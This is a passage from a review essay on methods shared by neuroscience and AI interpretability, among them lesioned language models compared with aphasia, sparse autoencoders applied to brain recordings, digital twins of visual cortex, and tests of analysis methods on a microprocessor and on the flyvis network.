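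Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five models with about a billion weights each. They worked on one layer at a time, zeroing 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the weights in one of seven matrices, four from the attention block and three from the MLP block. The damaged models described scenes, answered questions and repeated phrases. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the 112,426 outputs for symptoms from a text version of a clinical test. Human experts had validated this scoring on 561 texts. The researchers then compared the outputs with 6,000 responses from people with and without aphasia.

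All the symptoms they tested for appeared in the models, but in very different proportions.

| Symptom | Human responses | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Drifting off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently in people and models. In the texts that experts had scored, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with three in the models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did. As earlier studies had reported, the effects of some lesions resemble one type of aphasia more than another, but Roll and colleagues found that the differences from human aphasia outweigh these resemblances. The loops may come partly from the models always choosing the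 most probable token, which makes it easy for a text to get stuck. Some of the comparisons with people changed when the models chose tokens with some randomness.

Damage to MLP blocks tended to produce vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while damage to attention blocks did more to disrupt fluency and word forms. The difference was small on average but appeared in all three model families. Lesions in the last 30 percent of the layers had almost no effect. These findings do not depend on the models resembling patients, because the clinical test served as a detailed checklist of ways language can fail.

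Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, make a bolder claim, that damage to human brains can serve as an external standard for interpreting language models. They used a 13-billion-weight model that also accepts images. Instead of deleting weights, they added noise to some of those in one layer:

w′ = w(1 + ε)

where ε is a random number with an average of zero. The model then named pictures and completed sentences from clinical tests, and a program sorted its errors. For a picture of a sheep, "goat" is a semantic error and "sheeb" a phonemic one.

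The researchers also used data from about 200 stroke patients to predict the damage to each of 24 brain regions from a patient's mix of errors. For the best-predicted region, this explained 26 percent of the variation between patients. They then applied the same method to the model's errors to predict a hypothetical brain lesion, and compared it with the average real lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The match was better than with five random patients in 67.1 percent of the picture-naming conditions and 68.3 percent of the sentence-completion conditions.

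Fridriksson and colleagues argue that the method made this result very likely, though it didn't guarantee it. If the model makes mostly semantic errors, the formula predicts the damage typical of patients who make semantic errors, and the five comparison patients also make such errors. The two lesions should therefore resemble each other even if the error profile was generated at random. A fair control would run made-up profiles through the same steps. The researchers also excluded conditions in which the model almost always failed to respond or made nearly all its errors in one category, so the comparison left out some of the least human failures.

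The researchers acknowledge that the formula may have inherited one of their findings from the patients, that semantic and phonemic errors map to different pathways in the brain. They also report that the model made far fewer phonemic errors than patients do, probably because it handles words and pieces of words instead of sounds. Two of the researchers have stakes in companies that hold patents on the technology. The study shows that researchers can place a model's errors on a map of human lesions, but it gives little reason to think that the map describes the model.

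*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) used a program that classifies errors to guide lesions, and reported that these lesions isolated circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency. It describes the circuits as part of a densely entangled, distributed system, which fits the broad but imperfect separation found in the other studies.

### When the rest of the system compensates

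A lesion shows how the remaining system behaves, and that system may have changed. Timothy Otchy and colleagues demonstrated this in 2015 with zebra finches, songbirds that learn one song and repeat it all their lives. When the researchers temporarily silenced a brain area called Nif, the song deteriorated immediately. But after they destroyed Nif permanently, the song recovered within days. Nif normally sends signals to HVC, an area that controls the song. The sudden loss of those signals disrupted HVC's activity, which later returned to normal. Someone who had only silenced Nif would have concluded that the song depends on it. Similarly, rats performed learned movements badly when the researchers silenced their motor cortex, but recovered the skill after a permanent lesion.

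An artificial network with fixed weights can compensate for damage within a single run, though it can't recover over several days. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, in several families of language models. Later parts of the models often made up for some of the loss. This self-repair varied from prompt to prompt and sometimes overcompensated.

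Part of the compensation for a removed head needs no backup mechanism, because the model divides its activity by the activity's overall size before it produces a token. Suppose two parts contribute 3 and 4 in directions at right angles. The overall size is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the second contribution counts as 4/5 = 0.8. If a researcher removes the first part, the size falls to 4 and the second contribution counts as 1, a quarter more than before, although the second part's output has not changed. Rushing and Nanda also found units that normally cancel some of the head's contribution and so respond when the head is removed.

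An ablation that has no effect is poor evidence that the removed part does nothing. If either of two parts can supply the word "Paris", removing one at a time will make both look useless, and only removing both will reveal what they do. Roll and colleagues saw something like this in a model with 7 billion weights. Damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, but damaging several at once brought back the repetition loops.

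It is just as easy to read too much into a large effect. It shows that the network as it stands performs badly after that particular change, but a later part may be failing because it receives unfamiliar input, as HVC did. Replacing activity with realistic values reduces this risk. Researchers can also measure what a part adds directly to the output and compare it with the effect of removing the part. If it adds 3 to the score of the right token, but removing it lowers the score by only 1, other parts have made up the remaining 2. To imitate a permanent lesion, researchers could train the damaged network a little further. A quick recovery would suggest that the ability doesn't require that part, even if the original network relied on it.

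### Functional networks and graphs

Brain scanners measure thousands of places at once, and neuroscientists often want to know which of them work together. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a standard tool for this. It treats the recorded signals, X, as mixtures of hidden sources, S:

X = AS

where A records how strongly each source contributes to each signal. With two microphones in a room where two people are talking, ICA can often separate the voices, because they vary independently. In brain scans, a source corresponds to a group of places whose activity rises and falls together, which neuroscientists call a functional network.

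In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Gao and colleagues applied independent component analysis (ICA) to the MLP outputs of three language models. In GPT-2, switching off ten of the resulting networks, which together contain less than 2 percent of the units, lowered accuracy at sorting news articles from 86 to 56 percent. Switching off a random 15 percent of the units only lowered it to 85 percent, so ICA found units that matter much more than average.

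It is less clear what these units matter for. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the same procedure lowered accuracy to zero on five of the seven benchmarks. One of these tests whether the model can tell a positive film review from a negative one. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a score of zero means the model no longer gave usable answers. This looks like the outlier problem again, and random units are too weak a control to rule it out.

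The networks were also hard to find again in larger models. Liu and colleagues compared the networks from single texts with those from a larger sample and counted 2,716 matches in GPT-2 and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suspect that larger models divide their processing more finely, so ten components are too few. ICA's assumption that the data is a sum of independent sources may also fit these models poorly.

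Network neuroscience goes a step further and treats the brain as a graph, with regions as points and connections as lines. One common measure, modularity, asks whether the lines fall within groups more often than chance would explain:

Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of lines inside a group, d is the number of line ends at its points, and m is the total number of lines. For two triangles joined by one line, m is 7, and each triangle has an L of 3 and a d of 7, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. If all the points formed a single group, Q would be 0.

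The calculation works for any graph, but researchers must decide what counts as a connection in a language model. Correlated activity is a risky choice, because two units that both respond to commas will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The wiring is no better, because each block can receive the output of all earlier blocks, so nearly everything is connected to everything after it. For the method to be meaningful in a language model, a connection should represent a measured influence, such as the effect of changing one unit on another. The score should also be higher than in an untrained network with the same number of connections. Most importantly, the groups should predict something that wasn't used to find them, such as which abilities fail together after a lesion. Han and colleagues came close to this when they grouped tasks by shared units and then tested the groups with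 ablations, which did not require the model to be wired like a brain.

### Borrowing model reduction

Neuroscientists who model single cells have long faced a milder version of the interpretability problem, because they can write down a cell's equations and still not understand its behaviour. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the spike has four variables that change together: the voltage, V, and three variables, m, h and n, that describe how far the cell's membrane channels are open. Nobody can draw a four-dimensional picture, so later researchers reduced the model to fewer variables.

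Two facts about the variables make it possible to simplify the equations. First, m changes so much faster than the others that it is nearly always at the value it would settle to at the current voltage, so a fixed function of V can replace it. Second, h falls roughly as n rises, with their sum staying near 0.8, so 0.8 − n can replace h. That leaves only V and n, which can be plotted on a two-dimensional graph. The graph shows why a small push dies away while a slightly larger one sets off a full spike, which is hard to see in the original equations.

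The same strategy could help with artificial networks. A researcher would look for units that change together or settle quickly, replace them with something simpler, and study the smaller system. Researchers already do something similar when they analyse fixed points in recurrent networks. The strategy requires much of the network's activity to be redundant for the behaviour in question, but it doesn't require units to resemble cells.

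Liu and colleagues ran a crude lesion test in which they kept the ICA networks and switched off everything else. With 1,357 of its 9,216 units, a GPT-2 trained to classify film reviews was as accurate as the whole model, at 91.6 percent. But accuracy alone is a weak test of a reduced model. When judging whether sentences were grammatical, both larger models scored exactly 69.13 percent with very different numbers of units left. A program that calls every sentence grammatical gets the same score, so these reduced models may have lost the ability to tell the difference and may be giving the same answer every time.

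A good reduction of the Hodgkin–Huxley model has to fire at the right times in response to currents that were not used to build it. A reduced language model should likewise match the original's answers to new inputs, including its mistakes, and respond the same way when a researcher changes a part that both versions share.

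## Interpretability tools applied to brain data

Sparse autoencoders are best known as a tool for interpreting language models, but the idea behind them began as a theory of vision. Neuroscientists have since applied them, and several other interpretability methods, to brain data. They usually analyse an artificial network trained on recordings rather than the recordings themselves, so their findings initially describe only that network. Only an experiment can show whether the findings also hold for the animal.

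### From visual cortex to language models

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to explain why many cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to edges at one place and angle. They trained a program to learn a set of patterns from small patches of nature photographs. The program had to rebuild each patch by adding patterns together, with a penalty for using many at once. Most of the patterns it learned looked like short edges, similar to those that V1 cells prefer. In 1997 they described a version with more patterns than a patch has pixels, and suggested that V1 might encode images this way. The evidence is indirect, because other learning rules, including independent component analysis, produce similar edges from natural images.

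*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces how sparse coding entered language research. In 2012 Brian Murphy and colleagues compared sparse and ordinary lists of numbers that represent words. They tested how readable each position in a list was by asking people to find the one word that didn't belong with the others. Precision was 46 percent for the ordinary lists and 92 percent for the sparse ones, but both kinds predicted brain scans about equally well. By 2021 researchers were applying sparse coding to transformers, and sparse autoencoders followed in 2023.

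Like Olshausen and Field's program, a sparse autoencoder balances accuracy against using few patterns. The main difference is that the autoencoder calculates its answer in one step, which is much faster but less exact than the older program's search for the best combination of patterns for every new image.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a network has to represent three unrelated features, A, B and C, with only two units. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

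| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 |

Someone who studied only unit 2 would see its response rise for B, fall for C and stay unchanged for A. The unit would look like a scale running from C to B, although B and C are unrelated. Unit 1 responds identically to B and C, so it seems not to distinguish between them. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither reveals that the network represents three separate things.

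The directions do reveal it. To measure a feature, a researcher multiplies each unit's activity by the matching number in that feature's row and adds the results. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves the right answer. When A and B are both present, it gives 0.5 for each, half the correct value. A search for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that reproduces the activity would find A and B at full strength. An autoencoder applies one fixed formula to every case, so it can't measure both single features and pairs exactly.

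When all three features are present, the units have the same activity as when none are, so no method can recover the features from that activity. Superposition therefore works only if few features occur together.

### Mixed selectivity and superposition

Neuroscientists had their own reasons to doubt that studying single neurons was enough. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular picture in a particular kind of task. Rigotti and colleagues argued that this property, called mixed selectivity, is useful.

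The argument concerns cells that do more than add signals together. Suppose one cell signals A, another signals B, and a third should fire when exactly one of the two is present. No weighted sum of the first two cells, w₁A + w₂B + b, can be positive in only those cases. It would have to be positive for A alone and for B alone, and adding those two values gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. It would also have to be negative for neither and for both, and adding those values gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, a contradiction. But if another cell fires only when A and B occur together, the sum A + B − 2AB works, with values of 0, 1, 1 and 0. Cells with such responses give the activity more dimensions, so later cells can read out more distinctions. In the monkeys, the number of dimensions fell on trials when they made mistakes.

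Superposition and this kind of mixed selectivity can look the same in a single neuron, but they serve different purposes. A network in superposition has fewer units than features, so it mixes features to fit them all in. In Rigotti and colleagues' account, the brain has many more neurons than the task has variables, and mixing creates new combinations of those variables. Separating the mixture would recover the original features under superposition, but under mixed selectivity it could discard a combination that the animal needs.

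Presenting the features together helps to distinguish the two. If a neuron fires two extra spikes for A and three for B, addition predicts five when both are present, and a response of nine would show that the neuron also encodes the combination. Klindt and colleagues tried a version of this test on an artificial vision network. They added its activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled the activity for a picture of both. They had only ten such examples, and natural scenes can rarely be divided so cleanly into separate parts.

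A neuron can also look mixed because the experimenter showed the animal too few images to reveal a shape they share. Cammarata thinks the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 responds to such a shape. Few experiments last long enough to rule this out, because an animal can view only a limited number of images in a session.

### Sparse autoencoders inside a decoder

Ba's group builds sparse autoencoders directly for brain recordings. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) instead put one inside POYO+, a transformer that other researchers had trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. POYO+ takes the calcium signals of a group of neurons and predicts what the mouse was seeing or how fast it was running. Freeman and colleagues concentrated on V1 and on one kind of stimulus, stripes drifting in one of eight directions at one of five speeds.

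Just before its output, POYO+ summarises the recording in 64 numbers. The autoencoder rewrote these as 192 features and kept only the 20 strongest at any moment. POYO+ alone had identified direction and speed each about 45 percent of the time. With the autoencoder, both figures fell but stayed above 40 percent, while guessing would give 12.5 percent for direction and 20 percent for speed. The features were more selective than the original numbers. A typical feature responded to about 40 percent of the combinations of direction and speed, while a typical number responded to 90 percent.

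Some features also reflected the type of cell recorded, although nobody had trained POYO+ to identify cell types. Freeman and colleagues focused on two kinds of inhibitory neuron, known as VIP and SST after molecules they produce. In each of eight separately trained autoencoders, features linked to VIP cells had more negative associations with particular directions than features linked to SST cells did. This matches earlier findings that VIP cells are more sensitive to direction.

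The researchers then switched off the features for one direction, which mainly worsened the decoding of that direction. Switching off the features for SST cells lowered the accuracy of identifying SST recordings from 0.73 to 0.56 and had no significant effect on VIP recordings. SST accuracy didn't fall further because some of the remaining features carried information about both cell types.

These checks are good evidence that the features affect POYO+'s predictions, but weaker evidence about the mouse. Freeman and colleagues mapped each feature using the direction POYO+ predicted rather than the one on the screen, and POYO+ was wrong more often than right, although part of the analysis used only confident predictions. The SST result is also only half of a double dissociation, so identifying SST recordings might just be easier to disrupt. Finally, removing a feature from POYO+ changes nothing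 in the mouse. An experimenter could silence real SST cells and see whether the animal's perception changes, but that experiment might give a different result.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) studies another decoder, which turns recordings from electrodes in one person's brain into speech sounds. The person spoke sentences aloud, mouthed them silently or imagined saying them, and the decoder worked best for speech aloud. When the researchers gave it a recording of imagined speech but replaced all the activity in one of the decoder's layers with that layer's activity for the same sentence spoken aloud, the output improved greatly.

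Replacing a whole layer's activity with its activity from the spoken sentence had to make the decoder produce its output for that sentence, because everything after the layer depends only on that layer. Replacing part of a layer is more informative. Maghsoudi and Mishra found that a small group of channels in the first layer helped more than random groups of the same size, and that single units did little by themselves. This could help engineers build a device for people who can't speak, by showing where the decoder loses information about imagined speech, but it doesn't show that the brain keeps that information in a small group of cells.

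### Describing monkey neurons in words

A digital twin is an artificial network trained to predict the responses of recorded biological neurons. Its main attraction is that it can process a million images overnight, while a monkey might view a few thousand. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes how Andreas Tolias and colleagues built a well-known twin of the mouse visual cortex from neural recordings of mice watching action films.

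Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used twins to describe single neurons in words. Interpretability researchers already do this with artificial units, by showing a language model the inputs that activate a unit most and asking what they have in common. The study covered 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, all from macaques. The team ran 1.2 million photographs through the twins and picked the 15 predicted to excite each neuron most and, for neurons with enough background activity to suppress, the 15 predicted to excite it least. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned each picture in detail, then summarised what the captions shared. For V1 the summaries mentioned edges, fine or coarse stripes, and contrast, as neuroscientists would expect. For V4 they combined shape, colour and texture. One V4 neuron, for example, seemed to prefer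 glossy, round, eye-like shapes.

To test a description, the researchers used an image generator to make new pictures from it, varied their position, size and angle, and ran them through the twin. A description passed if its best picture produced a stronger predicted response than 95 percent of the photographs.

| Descriptions that passed | From the description | From random photographs |
|---|---|---|
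| V4, exciting | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% | 23.5% |

For suppression, the picture had to fall among the weakest 5 percent. The random photographs went through the same search over positions, sizes and angles, so the search alone doesn't explain the difference. Words worked less well for describing what suppresses V1 cells, perhaps because language has few terms for exact angles and stripe widths.

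All of these tests ran on the digital twins, which were built from recordings of the monkeys' neurons. No monkey saw the new pictures. Lad and colleagues call an experiment with live neurons an essential next step, and they cite earlier work in which similar twins made correct predictions about living animals.

The high percentages cover only the neurons that the twins predicted well, which were 84 percent of those recorded in V1 but 52 percent in V4. So the exciting descriptions passed for only about half of the recorded V4 neurons, and the rest may well be the hardest to describe. The pass mark is also fairly low. A picture could pass even if almost 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs (5 percent) did better, although the description was based on the top 15.

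The models' outputs may also match each other better than they match the monkey's neurons, because the caption writer, the image generator and the V4 twin all learned from similar photographs. If the twin overestimates a neuron's response to eyes because its training photographs were full of faces and animals, Gemini's description will mention eyes, the generator will draw them well, and the twin will respond strongly again. The random photographs don't fully rule this out, because they show only that the description captures something specific about the twin's version of the neuron. A recording from the monkey would show whether the real neuron also responds strongly to the generated images.

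### Twins that predict alike but differ inside

A twin's internal workings matter as well as its predictions if researchers want to use it to explain a brain area. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) built eight kinds of twin for mouse V1. All learned from the same recordings of three freely moving mice and differed only in the part that processes the image. The researchers then froze the twins and trained simple probes to read three things from their internal activity: the angle of a striped pattern, the presence of a faint target and the direction of moving dots.

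Twins that predicted neurons better usually contained more readable information. Across the eight designs, the correlation between the two was 0.88 for the faint target, 0.79 for the angle and 0.69 for motion, though the last could be due to chance. But two twins with nearly the same prediction scores (0.527 and 0.533) and nearly the same results for the faint target differed on the angle. A probe could read it with an accuracy of 0.776 from one and 0.614 from the other, compared with 0.125 for guessing among the eight angles.

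The researchers also measured how the twins' activity was spread across dimensions. They ranked the dimensions by variance and fitted a power law, in which the variance of dimension k is proportional to k^(−α). If α is 1, dimension 200 has a tenth of the variance of dimension 20, and if α is 2, it has a hundredth. Earlier recordings from mouse V1 gave an α close to 1. The twins' values were all higher, so their activity was more concentrated in a few dimensions than the brain's. Twins that predicted better had values closer to the brain's.

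Lima and colleagues conclude that prediction scores don't fully characterise what a twin represents. The correlations are rough because they come from only eight designs in one family, and a probe may fail to read the angle even when the twin represents it in another form. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who draws conclusions about the visual cortex from a single twin. If two twins predict equally well but work differently inside, at most one of them can work like the mouse. A sensible precaution would be to repeat the analysis in several twins and treat only what they share as a hypothesis about the brain.

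### Taking predictions back to living brains

In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues recorded neurons in mouse V1, trained a network to predict their responses, and used it to calculate the image that should excite each neuron most. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded more strongly than to control images, including ones based on the textbook idea that V1 cells detect simple edges. Many of the calculated images contained corners, curves or checkerboard patterns, which that idea doesn't predict.

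The same year, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did a similar experiment with V4 in macaques. They used a network to design unnatural-looking images meant to maximise activity at a recording site. At a typical site, the images raised the firing rate about 39 percent above its highest level in response to a set of natural images. They also tried the harder task of activating one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded.

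The approach works with sentences too. In a 2024 study by Greta Tuckute and colleagues, five people read 1,000 sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers used the scans and the internal activity of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, to build a tool that predicts how strongly the brain's language areas will respond to a sentence. They then used it to search about 1.8 million sentences for ones that should produce very strong or very weak responses. When new participants read the selected sentences, their language areas responded as predicted. Sentences with unusual grammar or meaning produced the strongest responses, and plain, predictable ones produced weak responses.

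These are the best cases of neuroscientists learning something new about the brain from a network. The researchers made their predictions before the experiment, and the animal's or person's responses could have proved them wrong. The unusual sentences also rule out some of the confounds that had inflated earlier brain scores, because a predictor that relied only on a sentence's position in a passage could not have predicted responses to isolated sentences.

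All three experiments confirm the network's predictions, but a network can predict the right response for the wrong reason. Zhiwei Ding, Tolias and colleagues went further with mouse V1. In their network, many neurons' receptive fields (the part of the scene to which a neuron responds) divided into two parts. In one part, the neuron responded to a texture wherever it was shifted, while in the other it needed a fixed pattern. They made images to test this and confirmed the predictions in live mice. Their hypothesis covers how a neuron responds to different images, not only which ones it responds to most strongly, but it doesn't describe the wiring behind those responses.

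A study of the salamander retina came closer to comparing a network with the actual circuit. In 2023 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues described a three-layer network trained to predict the responses of the retina's output cells. They compared units in the middle of the network with separately recorded interneurons, the cells between the retina's light detectors and its output cells. The responses matched well, even though the network had not been trained on interneuron recordings. The retina is an unusually favourable case because it is shallow, well mapped and mostly sends signals one way. Researchers have also compared a model of the fly's visual system, built from its wiring diagram, with recordings from individual cell types, but nothing comparable exists for the human language areas.

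### Two pathways between networks and brains

*Explaining Brain Computation Through Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* divides this work into two pathways. In the Mechanism-to-Brain pathway, researchers work out how a network does something and then look for the same mechanism in the brain. For instance, if they find a line attractor in a recurrent network, they might predict that a brief disturbance of a monkey's prefrontal cortex will die away along some directions in the space of neural activity and persist along others.

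The Brain-to-Mechanism pathway begins with a match between a model and the brain, such as a language model layer that predicts activity in a language area. Researchers would look for the features in that layer that make the prediction possible, switch them off, and see which of the model's abilities get worse. The result would suggest what the brain area might be doing. The two pathways are supposed to correct each other, so when a prediction fails, researchers would re-examine both the network and the theory.

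The second pathway has a less reliable starting point, the match between the layer and the brain area. If that match comes from sentence length, as much of it did in the data that Feghhi and colleagues re-examined, even a careful analysis will find features for sentence length. The weakness of the first pathway is that a network can contain a clear mechanism that no brain uses.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) sets out five principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms, based on experience in both fields. Researchers should choose the right thing to explain, test whether the system uses the information they have found, and work out what role a component plays rather than only whether it matters. They should then establish how the components are organised and check whether the account holds at different levels of analysis. Freeman and colleagues met the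 second principle for POYO+ by showing that switching features off changed its output, but their features are still only hypotheses about the mouse.

### The dispute over brain foundation models

The largest digital twins are now called foundation models of the brain, because their builders train them on huge collections of recordings and intend them for many uses. According to The Transmitter, Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink were among those that released or began building such models in 2026. In a debate published by The Journal of Neuroscience on 11 November, Brunton and Mineault discuss whether such models explain anything and whether an explanation has to include the body.

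Supporters point first to the experiments a good model makes possible. In the abstract of his talk *Foundation models and digital twins of the brain*, Tolias describes limitless simulated experiments that would be impossible at scale in a living animal. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a model that predicts brain responses to almost any sight or sound, and says researchers will be able to use it to test theories without human subjects. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* reports that the model was trained on over 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people.

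Some models partly carry over to new species, brain regions and tasks, which is a more theoretical reason for optimism. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* takes this as a sign that groups of neurons follow common rules that a machine can learn, but leaves open whether people will be able to understand those rules. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* asks whether people need to understand them. A traditional theory has to be short enough for a person to work through in their head, but an AI system doesn't have that limit, and a patient who benefits from a well-predicted treatment may not care whether anyone can state the theory behind it.

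Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, gave the main objection in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026): "You can't explain one black box with another black box." A scientist who replaces a brain with an equally mysterious network now has two things to explain. The objection is fair for a model that nobody has analysed, but it is less convincing as a permanent one, because researchers can study a network's internals, as Lima and colleagues did with their eight twins. Their results also show why researchers can't study only the network.

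Meta's promise is overstated for the same reason. A simulated experiment shows what the model predicts, and the prediction is trustworthy only in situations where someone has compared the model with people. That comparison is likely to be missing when a theory is about how the brain handles something unfamiliar. Simulations are more useful for choosing which of many possible experiments to run on volunteers.

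The other objection concerns the body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that a foundation model of an animal's brain and behaviour can give biological insight only if it takes the animal's body into account. The essay's best example is a dead trout in flowing water, whose body bends with the swirls behind a rock and surges upstream with no help from its brain. A network trained on videos and recordings of live trout might predict this movement very well but model all of it as the result of neural control.

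The strength of this objection depends on the question. A digital twin of V1 that predicts responses to photographs can do a great deal without simulated muscles, although even in V1 activity changes when a mouse runs. The objection is much stronger for walking or swimming, and researchers are already building simulated bodies of flies, mice and rats that a brain model can control. They could then switch off the brain model while the simulated water keeps flowing, and measure how much of the swimming remains.

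## Tests on systems whose workings are known, and proofs about finding circuits

Researchers can rarely check an explanation of part of a brain or a language model, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's standard methods on a machine that engineers designed and textbooks explain, to see how much of that explanation the methods would recover.

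### A computer chip as a laboratory animal

The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. The resulting simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording ran three games on it, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow to play the games for long, so they studied how the chip started each one.

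For the lesion experiment, they removed one transistor at a time and checked which games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors perform simple operations that any program can use, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to conclude from this result that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong. For example, one transistor might carry a 1 from the third column of a sum to the fourth. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry while it starts, removing the transistor stops only Donkey Kong.

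If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong from starting, and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a double dissociation. It would be correct to infer that starting the two games depends on different parts, but wrong to name those parts after the games.

The other methods also found real patterns that were easy to misread. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though none of the five that Jonas and Kording present had a direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were a by-product of the computation. A statistical method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's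 influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, some of which matched real parts of the design, namely the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. No analysis revealed the cycle of reading, decoding and carrying out instructions, which is taught to computer science undergraduates.

Jonas and Kording partly blame the behaviours, because starting a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once. They think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but point out that neuroscientists can rarely find a task that isolates one function of a brain.

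### From a designed chip to a trained network

A chip is an odd stand-in for a brain because engineers built it to run any program, so its parts can't be specialized for any one game. Training, by contrast, adapts a network's parts to its tasks, and Han and colleagues found units in language models that matter mainly for one kind of reasoning. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences between chips and brains should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it behaves the same way every time. That is a reasonable reply about noise and complexity, but it doesn't address adaptation.

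A trained network is a better test, and *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) used one called flyvis, which models how fruit flies see motion. Its builders took its 64 cell types and 604 kinds of connection from the fly's wiring diagram, then trained the connection strengths so that the model could judge motion in film clips. They released 50 separately trained versions. Nobody knows in advance how a trained version works, but flyvis is small enough that Dhawan could disable each kind of connection in turn, in ten of the versions, and use the measured effects as an answer key.

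The answer key depends on what replaces the disabled connection. The effect of connection j is

eⱼ = (M − M₋ⱼ) / M

where M is the strength of the model's response and M₋ⱼ is its strength after the replacement. As with outlier units in language models, replacing a signal with zero also removes its steady level, while replacing it with its average from other clips removes only the variation. Dhawan tested a popular shortcut, which estimates the effects of all connections without disabling each one. When the shortcut assumed replacement by zero but the answer key used averages, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.126. When both used averages, it was 0.872. The mismatch did much less harm to the shortlist. Both versions of the shortcut were good at separating the 20 most important connections from the rest, with AUCs of 0.933 and 0.970.

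A careless choice of average can make a search find a circuit that doesn't exist. When Dhawan took the averages from the same clip shown to the model, a search found small sets of connections (median size 4.5) that seemed to reproduce the model's behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. Only three of these sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output. The sets seemed to work because the averages carried information about the clip.

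The 50 versions also differed from one another. In real flies, cells called T4 and T5 detect motion. With the output of these cells silenced, 40 versions behaved normally on at most two of eight test clips, but two versions still behaved normally on six. The silencing also removed eight of the 34 cell types that feed the model's output, so the 40 versions may have lost their output rather than their ability to detect motion. In another test, Dhawan looked for a small set of cell types that would keep T4 and T5 tuned to their usual directions, and found one in 25 versions. All 25 sets included a cell type called Mi1, but much of the rest varied from set to set.

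Matching a fly's behaviour didn't show that a model shared the fly's mechanism. Flies see motion in reverse when a moving pattern swaps light and dark at each step. Many versions of flyvis, a network model built on the fly's wiring, show the same illusion at some speeds. But Dhawan also found it in ordinary image networks trained on the same task without that wiring.

These results are more encouraging than those from the chip, because the shortcut found most of the important connections and Mi1 appeared repeatedly. They still answer the objection, at least for this architecture, because the conclusions depended on the type of lesion and on which trained version was used, even though training had adapted the parts to the task.

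### Two fields exchanging tools

In The Transmitter's *Trading places*, Samuel Gershman argues that neuroscience and machine learning have been swapping aims. Neuroscientists increasingly judge a model by how well it predicts recordings, as Brain-Score does. Machine-learning researchers, who used to care mainly about prediction, now use neuroscience's methods to look for causes inside networks. Gershman thinks neither shift will bring understanding on its own, because prediction can't replace explanation and neuroscience's methods work poorly on any complex system, including the brain.

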